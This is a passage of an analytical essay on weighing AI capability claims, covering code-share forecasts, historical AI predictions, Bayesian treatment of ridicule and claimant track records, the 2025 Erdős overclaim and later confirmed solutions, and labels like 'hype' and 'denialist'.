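Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim a little over seven months after the forecast, partly by talking to Anthropic employees. It gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by counting only Anthropic's code, but the answer still depended on which code was included. AI wrote something like half of the merged code, meaning lines accepted into a code base that colleagues use or that the company might deploy, though a minority of teams had reached about 90%. With all code that was at all useful included, even scripts run once and thrown away, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood Research judged that the forecast had failed because it thinks most people mean something like merged code.

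The companies' own figures rose quickly after that. Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers then approved it. But Fortune (2026) gave a much lower range for most other businesses.

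| Whose code | Share written by AI | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (merged code) | about 50% | October 2025 |
| Anthropic (merged code) | over 80% | May 2026 |
| Google (new code) | 75% | April 2026 |
| Most other businesses | 20% to 40% | January 2026 |

No outsiders have checked the company figures, and the companies may not count in the same way. If the figures are accurate and comparable, the forecast missed its date everywhere. At Anthropic it came roughly true about a year late. For most businesses it was far too high, and Krishna's number was much closer. A 2026 Fortune article called the forecast "largely true" of Anthropic, but its evidence was that Claude had written nearly all of one product, Claude Cowork, which doesn't establish the share for the whole company. The article also gave the forecast's window as six to nine months.

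Redwood Research also worked out how much the miss should count against Amodei. "Three to six months" suggests that he thought success within six months was about 65% likely, which leaves 35% for a later date. The Redwood author, who had expected the forecast to fail, estimated that a full forecast of his own would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning that he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did. A likelihood ratio of that size is real evidence in the sceptic's favour, but anyone who thought well of Amodei's judgement beforehand should have lowered that opinion only somewhat.

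### Simon, Newell and Dreyfus

In a 1958 paper, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They also predicted that a computer would write music critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They had good reason for confidence, because they had recently built a program that proved dozens of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics.

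Ten years later, no computer was close to winning the world chess championship, and none had proved an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost thirty years after the deadline. In 1996, a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that people had failed to solve for about sixty years, though it is debatable whether that theorem is important enough to count.

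Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, said in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, that the field was in trouble. It compared the field's forecasts with its results and likened AI researchers to alchemists, who took some early successes as proof that they would soon make gold. It also noted that a ten-year-old had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program. Seymour Papert of MIT replied with a long memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. In 1967 the chess program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus, and a newsletter for AI researchers ran a headline celebrating the machine that could beat him. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, later recalled that he was the only member of the AI community who would be seen having lunch with Dreyfus.

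Dreyfus was right about the deadlines but too pessimistic about chess. He argued that masters notice promising moves through a kind of background awareness that a program could not match by counting out possibilities. Deep Blue won without any such awareness, by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Even if his critics were right about every fallacy in his essay, there was still no computer chess champion in 1968.

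Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, made a similarly confident forecast in 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Five years later, programs could match specialists at spotting particular things in particular kinds of scan, but none could do a radiologist's job. American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower forecast is easier to defend, but it wouldn't have justified his advice to stop training radiologists.

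### Why mockery does not make a forecast likely

Amodei made a mild version of the argument from ridicule at an appearance in March 2025. He forecast that AI models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two to four years. He granted that this "still sounds crazy to many people", then reminded the audience how wild early predictions about the internet had seemed and how they had turned out. That comparison adds support only if predictions that seem wild usually come true. His main argument, though, was that a trend he had watched since 2019 would continue. He put his confidence at 70% or 80% and said that people might instead spend ten years laughing at him.

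Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. People mocked many forecasts that later came true.
2. So if a bold forecast is true, people will probably mock it.
3. People are mocking this forecast.
4. So this forecast is probably true, or at least more likely than it seemed.

Step 1 is correct. Step 2 may also be correct, but a few famous examples can't establish it. Step 4 doesn't follow, because the argument includes no information about how often people mock forecasts that fail.

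Suppose forecasters make 100 bold forecasts about AI and 20 come true. Critics mock 15 of those 20 and 72 of the 80 that fail.

| | Came true | Failed | Total | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocked | 15 | 72 | 87 | 17% |
| Not mocked | 5 | 8 | 13 | 38% |
| All forecasts | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |

Step 2 is right that critics mocked three-quarters of the true forecasts. But only 15 of the 87 mocked forecasts are true, so learning that a forecast was mocked should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that it is true from 20% to 17%. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is the share of true forecasts that were mocked (75%) divided by the share of false ones that were (90%), or 0.83, which lowers the odds from 1:4 to about 1:4.8.

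In this example, ridicule is also a poor reason to dismiss a forecast. Although 83% of the mocked forecasts failed, so did 80% of all the forecasts, so nearly all the reason for doubt existed before the mockery. Escaping mockery is more informative, because the critics mock almost every false forecast. It nearly doubles the probability that a forecast is correct, from 20% to 38%.

Mockery can raise the probability that a forecast is true if critics mock a larger share of true forecasts than of false ones. If the critics in the example had mocked only 40 of the 80 false forecasts, then 15 of 55 mocked forecasts would be true, or 27%. This could happen when critics reserve their mockery for people who expect a steep trend to continue, and the trend does continue. AI benchmarks in the early 2020s may have fit this pattern, since most forecasters greatly underestimated progress on them. But nobody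 seems to have counted how often critics mocked true and false AI forecasts, so the real ratio is unknown.

The argument still persuades people because they mostly hear about the 15 mocked forecasts that came true. Those stories are accurate, and they are more interesting than those of the other 72. Most of the forecasters behind those 72 would rather not bring them up, and their critics have moved on. After November 2026, people naturally looked up who had scoffed at the idea of an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but far fewer go back to the Millennium Prize forecasts that failed.

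A reader who believed every ridiculed forecast would also believe contradictory things, because AI researchers laughed at Dreyfus for saying progress would be slow, and others laughed at enthusiasts for saying it would be fast.

### Aaronson on the burden of proof

In a 2009 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that he knew of no principle ruling out superhuman AI, but that it might plausibly take thousands of years. In December 2023, people who feared AI dug up the recording and ridiculed him. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson agreed that he had been wrong, and wrote that his mistake was to have "placed the burden of proof only on those saying a dramatic change would happen". He thought he had been expressing radical uncertainty, but in practice he had defaulted to guessing that things would stay much the same.

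Aaronson had said that his "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning that he didn't know even roughly how many digits the number of years until superhuman AI would have. Someone who took this literally might give equal chances to 1–10 years, 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000, which implies a 25% chance of superhuman AI within ten years and a 50% chance within a century. The limits of the range are arbitrary, and different ones would change the percentages, but someone that uncertain would not be justified in treating the next few decades as safe.

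He also recalls thinking in 2014 that it should be possible to build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying it and assumed they had a good reason.

The usual reply is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, so whoever predicts the upheaval bears the burden of proof. Bayes' rule supports this, since a claim with lower prior odds needs a larger likelihood ratio. But the maxim doesn't provide the prior odds. After Simon and Newell's predictions missed their deadlines, a forecast of human-level AI within ten years deserved low prior odds. A forecast that a trend measured over many years will stop next spring is also extraordinary, and whoever makes it should give a reason.

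Several readers defended Aaronson's 2009 view. One commenter, Steve E, told him that he had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones. The comment has some merit, because Aaronson notes that Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, whereas the progress came from making neural networks larger. Misha Belkin wrote that learning theory in 2010 suggested that such progress should have been impossible in the foreseeable future. He concluded that researchers had vastly overestimated how well they understood the theory. If Belkin is right, it was reasonable at the time to give such progress a low probability, but researchers didn't understand the theory well enough to justify a negligible one.

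Aaronson's lesson therefore applies to both sceptics and enthusiasts, and it doesn't support any particular date. "Not for a long time" is also a forecast, and anyone who makes it should be willing to put a probability on it. The forecasters who gave a 1% chance to an AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by July 2025 did this, and no AI had solved one by then.

### Ridicule with an argument in it

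One way to judge a mocking reply is to look at the factual claim that remains without the joke. In the newsletter's headline about Dreyfus and Mac Hack, that claim is that a program had beaten an adult amateur at chess. This was a fair answer to Dreyfus's remarks about how badly programs played, but it had no bearing on the forecast he had criticised, that a computer would be world champion by 1968.

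Tangermann's article on o1 has a similar gap. The headline is about "idiotic mistakes", but the article includes reports that people could check. A researcher found that the model kept suggesting illegal chess moves, and one user said it gave the wrong answer to a puzzle from OpenAI's own demonstration 75% of the time. These were reasons to distrust o1 in September 2024, but weak reasons to doubt what models would do in 2026. A reader who enjoyed the mistakes could easily go from distrusting o1 to doubting later models.

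Ridicule sometimes rests on a poor argument. When Aaronson began to take language models seriously, people ridiculed him for supposedly failing to see that GPT-3 was no different from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. ELIZA used a short list of handwritten rules to turn users' sentences back into questions. GPT-3 had learned from a huge amount of text and could write a passable essay on a subject no programmer had prepared it for. A reader could confirm this difference in an afternoon and then disregard the ridicule.

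A Stanford mathematics professor tested a forecast he doubted instead of ridiculing it. He had asked Brown about working together on hard problems, and was a little sceptical when Brown told him that general improvements in reasoning would eventually solve them. According to Brown's account in The Decoder, the professor then wrote after each new reasoning model came out to ask whether it could solve his problem yet. Brown sent him the output, and the professor replied that it was wrong. Each failure was evidence about that model, and a correct solution would have counted against his doubts.

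When a critic ridicules a claim, the reader should weigh any argument the ridicule contains, but only once. Someone who has already taken account of o1's illegal chess moves learns nothing more from the word "idiotic". If the ridicule contains no argument, the reader can judge it only by how the critic tends to use mockery.

Ridicule that comes after the outcome is even less useful, because everyone already knows how the forecast turned out. Shortly before the proof, Claude itself had put the chance of a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and had called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's entire comment on this, which was "lol". Häggström's post includes an AI-generated joke picture that somebody made in response to Tao's forecast of 2050.

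## The claimant's record and interests as evidence

People who cannot check a capability claim often know something about the claimant, such as how their earlier claims turned out or what they stand to gain from being believed. Either can be a good reason for doubt, and how strong a reason depends on how readily the claimant announces false results.

### A careful claimant and a careless one

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of the results a company might announce are real, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A careful company announces 90% of its real results and 10% of its unreal ones, which gives an announcement a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives odds of 9 to 9, so belief rises from 10% to 50%. A careless company also announces 90% of its real results, but 45% of its unreal ones. Its likelihood ratio is only 2, so the odds become 2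 to 9 and belief rises to about 18%.

An outside body then tests the result. Real results pass the test 95% of the time and false ones 1%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 95. A pass raises the odds that the result is real to 95 to 1 for the careful company and about 21 to 1 for the careless one.

| Chance that the result is real | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 10% | 10% |
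| After the announcement | 50% | 18% |
| After it passes the outside test | 99% | 95% |
| After it fails the outside test | 5% | 1% |

Reputation makes a difference of 32 percentage points to a reader's confidence before the test, but less than four points after it, whether the result passes or fails. A reader who had heard no announcement and knew only that a result had passed would be 91% confident that it was real. The companies' records are still useful to someone who relies on hundreds of passed results, though they matter little to someone deciding whether to believe one. About 4.5% of the careless company's passed results are unreal, compared with 1% of the careful company's.

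All this assumes that the test is equally hard for both companies to fool. If the careless company could choose its own test, and 20% of its false results passed, a pass would raise belief to only 51%. A test also settles only the part of a claim that it covers, so a proof passing Lean's check is no evidence either way about whether the result is new (a likelihood ratio of 1).

Records can also mislead because they depend on the difficulty of the field as well as the claimant's care. In the example, only half of the careful company's announcements are true, because real results are rare in its field. In an easier field, where half of all results are real, 67% of the careless company's announcements would be true, and it would seem the more reliable of the two. A fair comparison needs claimants who attempted work of similar difficulty.

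### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems is a good test of how much a bad record should count. Weil posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on eleven others. According to Marcus in *Erdosgate*, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck made a similar claim in a post that about 100,000 people saw.

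Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Nusca reports that he explained that "open" on his website meant only that he personally did not know of a paper with a solution. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined Hassabis in mocking OpenAI, writing "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Bubeck deleted his post the next day, Weil's came down too, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

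Bubeck said that people had misunderstood him. "Found" could mean either worked out or looked up, but Weil's "previously unsolved" is unambiguous. In a later explanation, which Marcus quotes, Bubeck pointed to his post of October 11, which said that GPT-5 had solved a problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". He had meant this as a joke. So he had accurately described one such case less than a week before the post that caused the trouble.

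This counts against a plan to deceive, since someone planning to pass off old solutions as new would hardly have explained beforehand what the model had done. But it makes the carelessness look worse because, as The Decoder pointed out, Bubeck knew what the model had done. Someone deciding how far to trust OpenAI's next announcement does not need to settle whether this was dishonesty or carelessness, because both make a company more likely to announce results that aren't real.

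### What GPT-5 had done, and why "open" misled

Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who ran the searches, describe them in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). For every problem that Bloom's site listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution despite that label. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten more. Some of the searches used internal OpenAI tools, but Sawhney and Sellke expected the ordinary ChatGPT interface to give similar results for any one problem.

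At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Erdős's problems and their published solutions were scattered across many places, so Sawhney and Sellke took "open" to mean roughly that at least one professional had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. As a graduate student, Sawhney had assumed that one of the problems was unsolved and spent some time on it before he found a 1976 paper that solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", didn't identify the problem.

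Some of the solutions were very hard to find. The mathematician Pommerenke had settled problem 1043 in 1961, in a brief remark between two theorems, and the main work was in an earlier paper of his in German. Even the standard review of the 1961 paper did not mention the remark. A 1984 paper had settled problem 515 by proving a more general result in different vocabulary, without mentioning Erdős or his problem, so an ordinary search would probably have missed it.

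The searches were therefore a real achievement. In the same exchange, Bloom called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough". GPT-5 also contributed a new idea on problem 848, and Sawhney and Sellke settled the problem by combining it with earlier suggestions from three people on the site. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, wrote that ChatGPT seemed only to have copied "someone else's homework". That is fair about the ten proofs, but it leaves out the work of finding them, which specialists had failed to do for decades.

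Another chapter describes a mistake that is harder to avoid than Weil's. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it produced an elegant and correct proof of one half of the answer. They were excited until they learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had given no source, although GPT-5 Pro later found Alon's paper in response to a fresh query. Experts who check only whether such a proof is correct can, in good faith, announce an old result as a new one.

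Partly because of these searches, Bloom, Tao and others began recording on the site when AI models had looked for an existing solution and found none. This made the label "open" a little more informative, since a problem is less likely to have a forgotten solution if several searches have failed to find one.

### How much one overclaim should count

Marcus connected the October posts with OpenAI's 2019 claim that its robot hand had "solved" Rubik's Cube. A conventional algorithm had worked out the moves, and the neural network had learned to carry them out with the hand. Marcus considered "solved" misleading and says that the company refused to correct it. The cases are similar because in both OpenAI credited its system with the part of the task that something or someone else had done.

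Two such cases suggest a habit, but they are six years apart, and an estimate of how often claims fail must also count those that held up. In July 2025, three months before the Erdős posts, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the Mathematical Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that former medallists graded the proofs instead of the Olympiad's own judges. A sceptic could have objected to that grading, but a Google DeepMind system earned the same score with official certification, so AI at the time could clearly achieve such a result.

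It is also unclear whose record the October posts should count against. The most natural choice is to count the mistake against OpenAI's announcements about mathematics, and to give it less weight as the people and procedures there change. Counting it only against Weil would be too narrow, because colleagues repeated the claim and nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked Bloom about it first. Landymore advised readers to treat breakthrough claims from anyone in the industry sceptically, but that would put Google DeepMind under suspicion for a mistake that its own chief executive had criticised.

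Landymore's advice makes more sense as a statement about base rates. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system went through 700 Erdős problems marked open and human experts evaluated its answers. Of the 13 problems they counted as addressed, five had solutions that seemed to be new and eight had solutions that were already in the literature. A reader who heard that an AI had solved an open Erdős problem therefore had good reason to suspect that the solution was not new, whatever the claimant's record.

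### The first solutions that outsiders confirmed

On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof of Erdős problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, which Harmonic's Aristotle then turned into a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes what happened after the announcement.

The problem's wording was vague, and people on the website's forum decided that Barreto's version was only a partial answer. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would also cover the version they had agreed on. The model answered that it would, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on January 6. Some people believed the extra step had come from a human observation, which would have meant that the AI systems had not worked alone. Barreto said this was a misunderstanding, and Tao vouched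 for him. A forum member, KoishiChan, then searched for an earlier solution and found none.

The October posts had been wrong about novelty, but this time KoishiChan searched for earlier solutions. Finding none was informative because KoishiChan had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved. If such a searcher finds an existing solution 80% of the time when there is one, a search that finds nothing is five times as likely if the result is new as if it is old. The checker's record therefore matters as well as the claimant's, and a failed search by someone who never finds anything would have been no evidence of novelty. It was harder to establish whether the systems had worked alone, because outsiders depended largely on Barreto's account.

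Mathematicians came to regard problem 728 as the first Erdős problem that AI had fully solved by itself. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* mentioned OpenAI's October overclaim, but only to explain why this result was different. There was little reason to hold the overclaim against the new result, because Barreto, not OpenAI, had announced it, and the forum had tested the points on which the October claim had failed.

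Tao was cautious about the result's significance. Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has seriously worked on many of the easier ones, so a problem can stay open for fifty years because nobody has tried hard to solve it. He estimated that AI could solve only one or two percent of the open problems with minimal human help. Carl Pomerance, an expert on the subject of problem 728, replied on January 11 that he could get a similar result by modifying an argument he had published in 2015, and soon wrote it up.

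More solutions followed that month. Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof for problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 contest for choosing China's Olympiad team. By November 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reported that most mathematicians regarded the January solutions as "low-hanging fruit". That judgement is about the solutions' importance and doesn't cast doubt on the proofs.

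*From Solvers to Research* lists about 60 cases in which AI worked with little human involvement and nobody has found comparable literature, and about 25 others in which somebody found comparable literature afterwards. So roughly three in ten of these results were less original than they first seemed, compared with eight of the thirteen in the earlier project that covered 700 problems. The two samples differ too much to show a trend, but three in ten is still a good reason to wait for a literature search.

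### OpenAI's next large claim

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI itself announced a much more important result. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n dots on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart. He thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians agreed. An OpenAI model found arrangements in which the number grows substantially faster. Bloom says in The Indian Express' *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics* that he ranked this among his ten favourite Erdős problems and, like most people, expected a proof of the conjecture.

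OpenAI published 19 pages of remarks by outside mathematicians with the announcement. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, had verified the result. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a human had written it. The Telegraph India's *OpenAI solved an 80-year-old puzzle* also quotes Daniel Litt, who called the result the first by an autonomous AI that he found exciting in itself.

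Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reproduces a TechCrunch report that reminded readers of the October posts almost at once. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* reported that the announcement came under "heavier scrutiny" than the company's earlier ones, and pointed to the outside commentary. The old mistake made reporters look for an outside check, which they found. The worked example suggests that a bad record should have about this much influence. But a few news reports cannot show what readers believed, or how much easier the announcement would have been for a company with a clean record.

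Bloom's support was stronger evidence because he had publicly contradicted OpenAI seven months earlier, which showed that he would object when a claim was wrong. OpenAI chose what to publish beside its announcement and could have left out unfavourable remarks. Such selection matters less than usual with a proof, because any specialist who finds an error can point to the line.

Even a run of confirmed results does not show a company's success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because outsiders don't know how many problems the companies tried. To measure a success rate, Bloom selected 68 of the 652 problems that were open in August 2026, based on interest and difficulty. Five AI models attempted all 68 in Lean without human help, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved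 none.

That score is compatible with the successes of the previous months. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*, a report on the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim, counts AI contributions to dozens of Erdős problems within a year. But those could come from hundreds of attempts at problems of every difficulty, and the companies may have spent far more than $300 on each. Even if every announcement was true, it would be badly wrong to infer from them that AI could solve most open problems.

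### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of marketing

A claimant's interests are harder to weigh than its record, which can be judged by counting past cases. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public because attackers could misuse its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations, including companies responsible for widely used software, so that they could fix flaws in their software first.

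Critics such as Marcus said in May that this was marketing or panic. The suspicion was reasonable, because a product said to be too dangerous to sell gets a lot of free publicity, and the claim flatters the engineers who built it. Anthropic also had investors to think about, since The Telegraph India reported after OpenAI's May announcement that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. On the other hand, a company that withholds its best model gives up sales, and one that calls its product dangerous invites regulation. Listing Anthropic's interests therefore doesn't show which way they pushed it overall.

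To the critics, Mythos Preview looked like a repeat of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, by some of the same people. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce spam or fake news. It released larger versions in stages, then the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was at OpenAI at the time and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

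But OpenAI's claim about what GPT-2 could do was correct. How much harm would follow was uncertain, which is why OpenAI presented the staged release as an experiment. The lack of apparent harm in the months afterwards is only weak evidence that the fear was excessive, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. The precedent is therefore a reason to doubt Anthropic's judgement of danger, but hardly its description of the model's skills.

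Outsiders could test the description. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos Preview and found a clear improvement on earlier models, which had themselves been improving quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a long attack on a company network, though only in a minority of attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected organisation.

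These results would have been very unlikely if Anthropic had invented the model's abilities for publicity. As in the worked example, a claimant's motive matters much less once someone else has tested the claim. The institute also has interests, because its importance depends on AI being risky and it needs the companies' cooperation to test models early. But it does not sell Mythos Preview, and it reported the limits of its own simulation, which made its results less alarming.

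The tests did not settle whether Anthropic was right to restrict the model. That depends on how well real organisations defend themselves, how soon other companies would offer the same abilities, and how much the delay helped the people repairing software. Outsiders still had to rely partly on Anthropic's judgement on these questions, so its interests remained a fair reason for caution. But Anthropic's account could be both marketing and true, because companies also advertise with true facts.

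### When everyone has an interest

An interest alone is not enough reason to dismiss a claim, because almost everyone who knows enough to judge an AI breakthrough has one. Hassabis and LeCun both worked for OpenAI's competitors when they mocked the October posts, and Google DeepMind announced nine Erdős solutions of its own within days of OpenAI's result in May. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on the limits of language models, so he has something to lose from an AI breakthrough. Mathematicians may not like to hear that a machine can do their work.

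Psychologists have studied how much charges of self-interest sway readers, but how much they should sway readers depends on likelihood ratios. Self-interest matters because it can lead a company to announce more of its unreal results. At worst, the company announces every result, real or not, so its announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader's belief stays at the prior, which was 10% in the example. Belief should fall below 10% only if the company is more likely to announce an unreal result than a real one, and a desire for publicity gives it no reason to favor unreal results.

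Belief in a claim can reasonably fall below the prior when the claimant withholds evidence it could easily provide. Suppose that companies with a real proof publish it 90% of the time, while those with a faulty one publish it 50% of the time. Companies then keep a real proof private 10% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time, so secrecy has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. The ratio would be closer to 1 if honest claimants often had good reasons for secrecy, as Anthropic arguably did with Mythos Preview. Garland (2026), in *An AI Breakthrough Just Solved An 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, is therefore right to conclude from the companies' interests that people should ask them for proof.

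A statement can also be more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. Bubeck had good reason to exaggerate the result of May 2026, but he told *Scientific American* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Bloom had admitted in his October correction that he had not known of ten papers that solved problems on his own list. Hassabis and LeCun stood to gain from OpenAI's embarrassment, and a reader could have ignored them for that reason, but anyone could still have looked up the ten papers.

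## Labels that discredit the claimant

A discrediting label is a word such as "hype", "doomer" or "denialist" that lowers a speaker's standing without addressing the evidence. Pointing out that a company sells the model it is praising gives readers a fact they can check and weigh, but calling its staff grifters does not identify what they gained or which of their statements was false. Both critics and enthusiasts of AI use such labels. Experiments on other topics suggest that a specific charge of fraud or bias can lower belief in a scientific claim about as much as a flaw in the evidence does, but that a label alone often has little effect.

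### Motives, minds and camps

Some labels imply a bad motive. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review published Will Douglas Heaven's essay *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could do nearly everything a human mind can. The essay quotes Tina Law, who studies technology policy at the University of California, Davis, as saying that "hype is a lucrative strategy for tech firms". "Hype" can also mean exaggeration, which anyone can test by comparing the claim with the evidence. It becomes a discrediting label when the critic skips that comparison. Sceptics are also accused of bad motives. The people who called Gary Marcus a hater in September 2024 implied that he criticised AI only because he disliked it.

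Other labels imply an unsound mind. Mind War's newsletter essay *AGI and the Tower of Babble* attributes belief in AGI to psychology and compares it to a cult. Critics also apply "AI psychosis", a term for delusions that develop during long conversations with chatbots, to enthusiasts who show no sign of illness. The political scientist Yascha Mounk applies a milder label to skeptics in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, which calls attempts to play down AI "little more than cope", slang for a belief that someone holds because it is comforting.

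A third kind of label assigns the speaker to a camp. Heaven counts David Krueger, who works at the University of Montreal and expects superhuman AI to kill everybody, among "a younger generation of doomers". Critics of AI are called "denialists", as in "The rise of AI denialism", an article by Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (January 2026) objected that people who use the word can "declare victory, and move on" without dealing with the other person's views, and that it makes critics look mentally disordered. The word both puts critics in a camp and suggests that everyone in it is refusing to face reality.

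One reader who commented on Mounk's essay insulted both sides. The comment praised Mounk for breaking with the "Luddite impulse" and called doubters "ostriches", then warned against "hype grifters". The reader also argued that language models lack any lasting representation of the outside world, and that companies cannot profit by investing trillions to earn billions. Anyone can assess these two arguments without deciding who is a Luddite or a grifter.

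### Heaven's comparison of AGI to a conspiracy theory

Heaven says a conspiracy theory needs three things: a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation from the horrors of this world. He thinks belief in AGI more or less has all three.

Heaven's best evidence is for the first. Many enthusiasts were disappointed by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025. They moved their predictions to a later date rather than concluding that AGI was out of reach or that language models would not lead to it. But predicting a later date is consistent with Bayes' rule when a model turns out somewhat worse than expected. Postponing the prediction would be a fault only if no result could make these people less confident that AGI is coming, and their response to a single disappointing release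 can't establish that. Heaven acknowledges that "maybe they're right".

He also concedes that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy and that the analogy isn't perfect, and he says he does not mean to dismiss the "very real, often jaw-dropping results" of people in the field, including those who believe in AGI. His essay is therefore compatible with almost any capability claim about an existing system. But the title calls AGI a conspiracy theory outright, so someone who sees only the title would not know this.

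The term also fits badly if taken literally. *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* (Wood and Douglas, 2015) defines a conspiracy theory as an allegation that powerful people or organisations are secretly plotting to achieve some goal by systematically deceiving the public. AI companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI, and Heaven acknowledges that the believers do not accuse any secret group of holding it back. Late in his argument, he suggests that the puppet masters may be the company leaders who promote AGI and profit from it. That charge concerns the leaders' interests, which readers can weigh as they would any other claimant's, without the comparison to conspiracy theories.

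When Heaven suggested to Krueger that AGI sounded like an article of faith, Krueger called this "completely backwards". He thought the article of faith was that AGI won't arrive, and that the sceptics were denying the obvious, though he admitted that nobody knows for sure. Since each side can accuse the other of faith, the accusation doesn't help a reader choose between them. Dated predictions would help more, because one side would eventually have to explain a failed prediction.

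### Mounk's three forms of denial

Mounk, by contrast, thinks too much of the coverage in respected American outlets is "AI denialism", which he divides into three forms. The first is to dismiss AI as incompetent. The second is to call it a "stochastic parrot", a 2021 paper's term for a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The third is to say that AI will have little effect on the economy.

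He argues against all three. He replies to the first that chatbots are already very good at translation, coding and medical diagnosis, though he concedes that they still invent a quotation when they can't find the real one. He replies to the second that explaining how a system works does not make its abilities disappear. This is a good answer when the claim is about capability, because whether a model has proved a theorem doesn't depend on whether people think "parrot" is a fair description of it.

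Mounk is less convincing on the third. He says that firms need time to reorganise around a new technology, and that the internet transformed the economy even though the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. Those are reasons to expect a delay, but they don't show how large the effect will be. A "denialist" is normally someone who rejects established facts, whereas an economist who expects AI to have little effect on employment is making a forecast. Mounk himself writes that it is "at best an open question" whether new kinds of job will replace the ones that AI eliminates.

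Mounk also criticises Jia Tolentino of *The New Yorker*, who wrote that AI is "gross" to her and that she has never used ChatGPT. He compares her to a priest who denounces railways and boasts that he has never ridden on one. Someone who has never used a tool does have less evidence about what it can do. But Tolentino's complaints, as Mounk quotes them, include biased output and the loneliness and dependence of frequent users, and people could become dependent on ChatGPT because it works well.

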